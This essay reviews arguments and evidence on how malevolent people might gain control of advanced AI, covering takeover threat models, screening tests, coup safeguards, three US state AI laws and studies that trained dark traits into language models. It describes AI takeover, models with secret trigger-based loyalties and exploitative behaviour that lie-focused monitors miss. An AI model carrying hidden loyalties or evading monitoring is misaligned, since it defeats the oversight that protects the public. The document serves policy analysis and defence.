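Companies and states are competing hard to build advanced AI, but competition under law differs greatly from violent struggles, where the claim that competition brings malevolent people to power is strongest. A chief executive who lies to the board can lose the job, employees can resign or speak to journalists, and courts can block a merger or a government order. Berry and Fowler found little evidence that chief executives affect their companies' performance. This is only modestly reassuring, because the firms they studied needed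 human workers and faced ordinary competitors.

In Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, Davidson argues that someone who tries to seize power illegally is not a typical human being, or even a typical executive. Most people would refuse to take over the world, so those who try are more likely to have strong dark traits.

Ruthless people could be far more overrepresented among those who try to seize power than among those who win it lawfully. Suppose that 3% of the people in a position to seize power are ruthless. If they are 20 times as likely as the others to try, they make up about 38% of those who do. If they are only 1.3 times as likely as the others to win a lawful contest, they make up about 4% of the winners. The figure of 20 is invented, but it seems reasonable that scruples would deter people far more from attempting a coup than from seeking a promotion.

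Davidson thinks that whether someone seizes power depends mostly on their respect for law and for other people's freedom, and less on their long-term goals. This suggests that an attempt to seize power is strong evidence that a person will break rules, but weaker evidence that they are cruel. In a race, some people might seize power because they fear that a worse rival is about to.

A race could also weaken the laws that separate the two kinds of contest. In a hypothetical scenario from 80,000 Hours, fear of China leads the American government to put all AI development under a secret council of officials and company executives. Militaries might also deploy AI before it has been properly tested. If companies replace most of their employees with AI, fewer people will be left to object. An arms race may thus lead to malevolent rule mainly by weakening checks on whoever is already in charge,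 rather than by promoting worse people.

Davidson leans towards thinking that a human takeover would be worse than an AI takeover. He expects AI systems to be kinder than most people, because developers train them to be, and less likely to be vengeful or sadistic. Several readers disagreed in the comments on *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* at LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers. They argued that AI training often produces goals nobody intended, and that an AI pursuing such goals might well wipe out humanity, whereas most tyrants want living subjects. Another reader replied that past conquerors spared people partly because they needed help, and that a ruler with AI might not need it. Davidson's point about who would attempt a takeover holds whichever outcome is worse.

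### Power could concentrate without a villain

Hadshar doubts that extreme concentration of power would require a coup. In her interview with Qureshi, she describes a United States in which elections continue but few people have jobs. Political parties use AI from large technology companies to help choose candidates, who compete to offer voters the most generous payments. Voters are richer than before and have little reason to complain. Meanwhile, a small group decides foreign policy and investment, and influences what everyone else believes.

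Economic incentives could make governments less responsive to citizens without anyone planning it. Governments currently depend on people who work and pay taxes. If most revenue came from AI companies instead, officials would have weaker selfish reasons to care what citizens wanted, as is often true of rulers in oil-rich autocracies. The public might also find it hard to recognise the change, because they would be relying on AI to make sense of a fast-moving world.

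Almost everyone would lose influence in such a world, including many people who are powerful today, so they might well organise to prevent it. Hadshar thinks they could fail because events move too fast, other crises distract them, or the new elite shares enough of its wealth to buy them off. In *New 80k problem profile*, the post that introduced her work, she says researchers disagree about whether such economic forces or deliberate seizures of power are the greater danger. When Qureshi asked her to choose, she said she worries more about powerful people actively trying to take control, and she expects there will be some.

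If control of transformative AI concentrates gradually, the people who end up in charge may be no more malevolent than other successful executives and politicians. But a few executives and politicians are malevolent, and an ordinary person might behave worse after years without effective opposition. Selection for malevolence is therefore only part of the danger, unless power tends to make people behave better.

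### The case for giving a few people secure control

*Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages*, a LessWrong essay, argues that most people now in powerful positions would produce good outcomes if they had complete and secure control of an obedient artificial superintelligence (ASI), an AI that far exceeds human abilities. It estimates a 90% to 99% chance of a good or very good result and a 1% to 10% chance of something horrible.

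The psychological argument starts from the claim that most people wish others more good than harm, and that their circumstances strongly affect how they behave. Historical rulers' circumstances were terrible for anyone's character, because they faced constant rivals and losing power could mean torture or death for themselves and their families. A ruler protected by superintelligence would have no such fears. The author argues that a ruler with vast wealth could also make everyone rich without noticing the expense, whereas Russian nobles exploited their serfs because freeing them would have made the nobles poor. The author learned about serfdom entirely by asking AI models, so the example illustrates the argument but does little to test it.

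Better information should help too. In the Soviet Union, a regional party chief promised Khrushchev he would triple meat production, then had so many animals slaughtered that he damaged production for years. An honest superintelligence could have exposed the plan at once. The author expects that over decades or centuries a secure ruler would listen to criticism and such advice, and become a better person.

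A separate argument for having few controllers is that if many people had AI that could invent weapons and build still more powerful AI, the most vicious of them might strike first, and nobody could prepare a defence against every new weapon. Preventing this might require watching everyone constantly, which would give enormous power to whoever did the watching. The author would prefer to slow AI development, and thinks a small cooperative group would be safer than a single ruler.

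The essay accepts much of the selection claim, since it says that competition for power favours bad people and makes them worse. Althaus and Baumann want to keep such people from winning, while this author wants to end the competition, which somebody must first win. The author judges that the powerful are only modestly worse than average. That may be true of elected leaders and chief executives, but it is much less likely to be true of people who take control by force, so the estimate of 1% to 10% looks too low for them.

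One commenter objected that ordinary callousness is dangerous enough, because many powerful people will hurt others for even a small gain. The author replied that a ruler with superintelligence would have nothing to gain from hurting others. That reply addresses greed better than the desire for status or revenge, which material wealth doesn't satisfy. Readers also disagree about generosity. One reader of Hadshar's post expects people with almost unlimited resources to run out of things to buy for themselves, so even weak altruism would determine how they use the rest. A reader of Davidson's essay points out that people in rich countries already have far more than they need, keep wanting more, and share little with strangers.

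Reflection also may not improve everyone. In an earlier note, *Two sources of human misalignment that may resist a long reflection*, Althaus argues that some malevolent people approve of their own cruelty and regard empathy as weakness, while fanatics treat doubt as evil. He also quotes Holden Karnofsky, who sees no reason to assume that a head of state with terrible values would become nice after gaining power. Karnofsky thinks some rulers would want AI to promote their religion rather than help them question it.

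Nobody has held the kind of power the LessWrong essay describes, so we can't tell from history whether it would improve people. The author admits this and calls the estimates very uncertain. But the security that is supposed to make a ruler kinder would also make it impossible to remove one who stayed cruel.

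## What could keep malevolent people from power, and would it work?

If a ruler with secure control of advanced AI would be impossible to remove, measures against malevolent leaders have to work before anyone gains that control. Althaus and Baumann propose testing people for malevolence, making political competition less ruthless, and taking care over whose minds and judgements shape powerful technology. Researchers who study AI-enabled coups also propose limits that would bind any leader, malevolent or not. *Risks from malevolent actors*, a short profile by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, rates work on the problem as "sometimes recommended". This is below the organisation's top priorities because its staff know of fewer good opportunities to help, although they also know of very little existing work.

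### Screening people before they gain power

A candidate for high office can easily guess which answers to a questionnaire sound decent, so Althaus and Baumann want researchers to develop a measure of malevolence that a clever person can't manipulate by lying or acting.

Interviews with former colleagues, friends and partners are harder to manipulate than a questionnaire, but a malevolent person may have charmed or bribed them. Investigators could also search for past misconduct. Political rivals already do this during election campaigns, though partisans need very strong evidence before they turn against their own candidate. Some psychologists have tried tests that measure a trait through a task whose purpose is hidden. Althaus and Baumann looked at this research only briefly and found that the few tests of this kind seem to have low validity.

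Brain measures might be the hardest to fake. A scanner could record whether someone reacts to another person's pain with distress, indifference or pleasure. But to build such a test, researchers need people they already know to be malevolent. Most of those are diagnosed psychopaths, who differ from the controlled, strategic people the test is meant to catch. Many neuroscience studies are also too small to give reliable results. Some people would object to judging anyone by a brain scan instead of by their conduct.

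Althaus and Baumann compare screening to a security clearance. Before granting top-secret access, American investigators interview a person's former spouses, colleagues and neighbours, review psychiatric records and sometimes use a polygraph. People would find this outrageous for a routine job but accept it where the stakes are high. However, clearances mostly catch impulsive behaviour such as crime and drug use, which the most dangerous people avoid. Elected leaders may also not need a clearance, and one Czech reader of their essay says the Czech president holds office without one.

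A trusted test for malevolence could still help when people already suspect someone. Many of Hitler's and Stalin's contemporaries thought them malevolent, but saying so was dangerous, and without objective evidence others could dismiss the accusation as slander. A public test result would have let people who shared the suspicion act together.

### What a 90% accurate test would find

Suppose that a test is right 90% of the time, both for malevolent people and for everyone else. If a share *p* of the candidates is malevolent, the share of flagged candidates who really are malevolent is

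0.9*p* / (0.9*p* + 0.1(1 − *p*))

The table gives the results for 1,000 candidates. The last column is for the case where most malevolent candidates know how to fool the test, so it catches only 30% of them.

| | 3% malevolent | 20% malevolent | 3% malevolent, most fool the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malevolent people flagged | 27 | 180 | 9 |
| Other people flagged | 97 | 80 | 97 |
| Malevolent share of those flagged | 22% | 69% | 8% |
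| Malevolent share of those who pass | 0.3% | 2.7% | 2.3% |

When 3% of candidates are malevolent, nearly four in five of the people flagged are innocent. The test can still be useful if a post has many good candidates. Selectors could reject everyone flagged and cut the malevolent share from 3% to 0.3%, but they would wrongly reject 97 innocent people in every 1,000 candidates. They could instead give everyone flagged a second 90% accurate check. The malevolent share would then rise from 22% of those flagged once to 71% of those flagged twice, but only if the two checks made independent mistakes. They may not, because a candidate who charms the examiners has probably also charmed the old friends they interview.

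The last column is more worrying, because there the test barely lowers the malevolent share and certifies the most skilful deceivers as trustworthy. Researchers might not notice, since people who fool every test would look normal in their data.

Screening does the most good where selection is harshest and many contenders are malevolent. The 20% in the table is the share of ruthless winners in the earlier example of three rounds of competition. But in such places the winners can control the examiners. Someone who has just seized power by force won't submit to a test, and could order doctors to declare his rivals psychopaths. Althaus and Baumann acknowledge the danger of false accusations, and in later discussion one of them suggested that better science would make them harder to sustain. That is plausible where courts and journalists can check the results, but a dictatorship would have neither.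 Screening is therefore more practical in a civil service, an army or an AI company under the rule of law, where the 3% column probably fits better.

Testing could also be unfair, because it may bar people for a trait they didn't choose rather than for anything they did. Althaus and Baumann reply that employers already select for partly innate traits such as intelligence. But failing a test for malevolence could mark someone as wicked, which failing an intelligence test doesn't. One of the two has since suggested keeping the results confidential and using them only for very influential posts, such as legislators and the heads of leading AI companies. *What is malevolence?* argues that people can deny someone power and still treat them with compassion. It adds that if people regard every dark trait as unforgivable, they will hide their own and be slower to suspect others.

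Organisations may not want such a test. A ruthless leader might help a party win elections or a company drive hard bargains, so organisations that screened such people out could lose to those that didn't. The workplace study by Anderson and colleagues doesn't show whether this happens, because it measured how much power disagreeable people had, not whether their employers benefited from them. But employers have been keen on much worse tests. American companies gave about 1.7 million polygraph examinations to staff and applicants in 1985, three years before the practice became illegal.

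### Changing the contest

Better rules could keep malevolent people out of power even if nobody could identify them. Besides political stability and democracy, Althaus and Baumann suggest rewarding cooperation between parties, perhaps through electoral reform. They also suggest putting more women in leadership, because dark traits are more common among men.

Only some of these measures act on selection. Enforcing the law lowers *m*, the relative chance of success for ruthless contenders. Electoral reform might lower it too, if candidates needed votes from their rivals' supporters and lost them by campaigning viciously. Althaus and Baumann offer no direct evidence, though, that this would keep malevolent people out. Promoting women changes who enters the contest, but a contest that still rewarded ruthlessness would favour the more ruthless women, just as it favours the more ruthless men. Checks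 and balances mainly restrain whoever wins, though they may also make office less attractive to people who want unlimited power.

Althaus and Baumann call the promotion of democracy and stability "rather crowded". Tens of millions of people already work on political stability, the rule of law or opposing dangerous ideologies, and constitutions already contain many of the best ideas. This is a reason to doubt that one more person or donation would achieve much, but not that the measures themselves work. If the selection claim is right, the rule of law may be the most important protection. A more serious difficulty is that some voters seem to like strongmen, so a fair election can bring one to power.

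Althaus has since grown more pessimistic about technological solutions and more optimistic about investigative journalism and about prizes or legal funding for whistleblowers. Journalists and whistleblowers could help voters and colleagues recognise dangerous contenders in time. One reader objected that most voters follow group loyalty and the state of the economy. Althaus agreed, but replied that a few per cent of voters decide many elections, and that reporting may matter most before a party has rallied behind its candidate.

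### Limiting what any leader can do

Other safeguards don't require anyone to judge a leader's character. This is a large advantage, because people with ordinary personalities might also abuse the power that advanced AI could give them. 80,000 Hours' *AI-enabled power grabs* describes several of these safeguards, based largely on Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar's report on AI-enabled coups.

Companies could share powerful AI capabilities with several independent parties so that no small group has exclusive access. They could also monitor how their staff use the AI and restrict "helpful-only" models, which follow any instruction. They could help prevent secret loyalties by publishing how they intend their models to behave and letting experts inspect the models for hidden aims. Armies could require several independent authorisations for extreme actions and build AI systems that refuse to attack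 civilians.

These measures have drawbacks and gaps. Sharing powerful AI widely also gives more people the chance to misuse it. Inspectors may not find a hidden loyalty in a model, since researchers at Anthropic have shown that a model can behave normally until it encounters a secret trigger, and that standard safety training may not remove the trigger. The most basic weakness is that a chief executive who wants to misuse a company's AI may be able to switch off its monitoring, so someone outside the executive's control needs to find out if that happens.

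### What three state laws add

Three American states have passed laws that could help keep malevolent people from power. California's SB 53 is already in force, and New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and places most duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish and follow a safety framework. It must describe how they protect unreleased models from unauthorised changes or transfers, including by insiders, and how they manage catastrophic risks from their own use of the models. They must also send the state regular summaries of their assessments of those risks.

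SB 53 also requires large developers to give employees responsible for safety an anonymous way to report dangers. Officers and directors see the reports every quarter, but if a report accuses one of them, the company doesn't have to share it with that person. This is the provision most clearly aimed at misconduct by a company's own leaders.

The law is much weaker on attempts to seize power. Its definition of catastrophic risk covers only incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The model must also help create a weapon of mass destruction, escape control, or carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight. As the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out, an attack that a person directs a model to commit falls outside the definition, however large it is. A chief executive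 who ordered a company's AI to help with a coup might therefore legally create no "catastrophic risk". The rule about unauthorised changes has a similar weakness, because the chief executive may be the person who authorises them.

California protects any employee who reports a reasonable suspicion that the company has broken the law, which includes failing to follow its own framework. If a framework promises to record all internal use of the strongest models, staff can report an executive who turns off the recording. But contractors, who often do safety testing, aren't protected, and the state's fine for retaliation is at most $10,000. Employees can also sue for damages, which may deter a large company more.

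New York adopted the final version of its law in March 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, the law uses California's definition of catastrophic risk, so it has the same gap. However, it lets members of the public report safety incidents. According to PolicyRisk, a service that summarises legislation, large developers may not run a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure of their owners, including anyone with at least 5% of a private company. This could reveal that someone was quietly gaining control. None of the section headings the New York State Senate lists for the act is about whistleblowers, but the Institute for Law & AI notes that New York's general whistleblower law is broader than California's and covers contractors.

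Illinois goes furthest on outside checks. From January 2028, large developers must hire an independent third party to audit their compliance every year. The other two states have no equivalent requirement, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A draft of California's SB 53 would have required audits from 2030, according to a California State Assembly analysis, but the final law doesn't.

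An auditor could discover that a company had stopped monitoring its executives if the company's framework required that monitoring. Finding a secret loyalty inside a model is much harder, and a yearly compliance check might not include looking for one. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that the Illinois law closely follows the definitions in the other two laws.

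State laws would also do little to stop a president from acquiring AI systems loyal to one person, even if the developer were in California. SB 53 excludes lawful activity of the federal government from its definition of catastrophic risk, and it doesn't apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's federal contract.

### Brain scans, AI training and genes

Althaus and Baumann also discuss technologies that could give a few people's minds unusual influence. If scientists learn to scan a human brain and run a copy of it on a computer, the first people copied might shape the economy and politics that follow. Althaus and Baumann would screen those people for malevolence, along with anyone whose feedback guides the training of very powerful AI. Screening is easier here than in an election, because the people running a project can choose a small group and turn away anyone they doubt. But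 it still needs a test that works, and somebody has to screen the people running the project. Competition between the copies could also favour the more ruthless ones later.

As with politicians, competition might select for malevolence in AI systems, even without any malevolent person involved. Traits such as psychopathy presumably evolved in humans because they were sometimes advantageous, and training in which many AI systems compete could reward similar behaviour. Althaus and Baumann therefore recommend training environments that reward cooperation and trustworthiness.

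Lulla, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment*, tested how easily they could induce dark traits directly in language models. They gave seven models from OpenAI, Google and Meta a small amount of extra training on personality questionnaires. To make a Machiavellian version of each model, they supplied the most Machiavellian answer to each of 36 items. They made other versions for narcissism, psychopathy and all three traits together, and four more from the opposite answers, for a total of 56 altered models. They then gave these models a different questionnaire, a set of moral dilemmas and a game with three opportunities to gain by lying.

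| Average result | Original models | Machiavellian versions | Versions with all three traits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machiavellianism, on a scale from 1 to 5 | 2.73 | 4.22 | 3.99 |
| Endorsed harm that served no greater good | 22% | 54% | 44% |
| Endorsed harm that served a greater good | 50% | 71% | 72% |
| Lies told, out of 3 | 1.03 | 1.43 | 1.44 |

Training on the opposite answers lowered the models' dark trait scores. The experiment suggests that a little training data can greatly change a model's apparent character, which an insider could exploit. It doesn't test whether competition makes AI systems malevolent, because the researchers supplied the dark answers. The models only chose among options in written tests, and the extra training made them worse at following other instructions. All seven models date from 2025 or earlier.

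In a follow-up, *Exploitation Without Deception*, Berg and Lulla (2026) strengthened internal features linked to dark traits in one of the same models instead of retraining it. The model became more exploitative and callous but no more deceptive, so monitoring only for lies could have missed the change. When they strengthened features chosen by labels such as "narcissistic", the model's self-descriptions became darker, but its choices in everyday scenarios got no worse. Questionnaires may be misleading for AI as well as for people, though Berg and Lulla ran only five trials of each condition.

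The most controversial proposal in the 2020 essay is that if people come to use genetic enhancement, they should also select against strong dark traits, for example by avoiding embryos with genetic scores in the top 1% for those traits. Althaus and Baumann don't advocate enhancement itself. They mainly worry that parents who use it might otherwise have extremely intelligent children who are also sadists or psychopaths. They warn that attempts to create "better" humans have led to atrocities, and that a regime could label independence as antisocial and select for obedience. They think it is too early to advocate the idea publicly. Selection would also work slowly, since the children would need decades to reach positions of power, and people may build transformative AI well before then.
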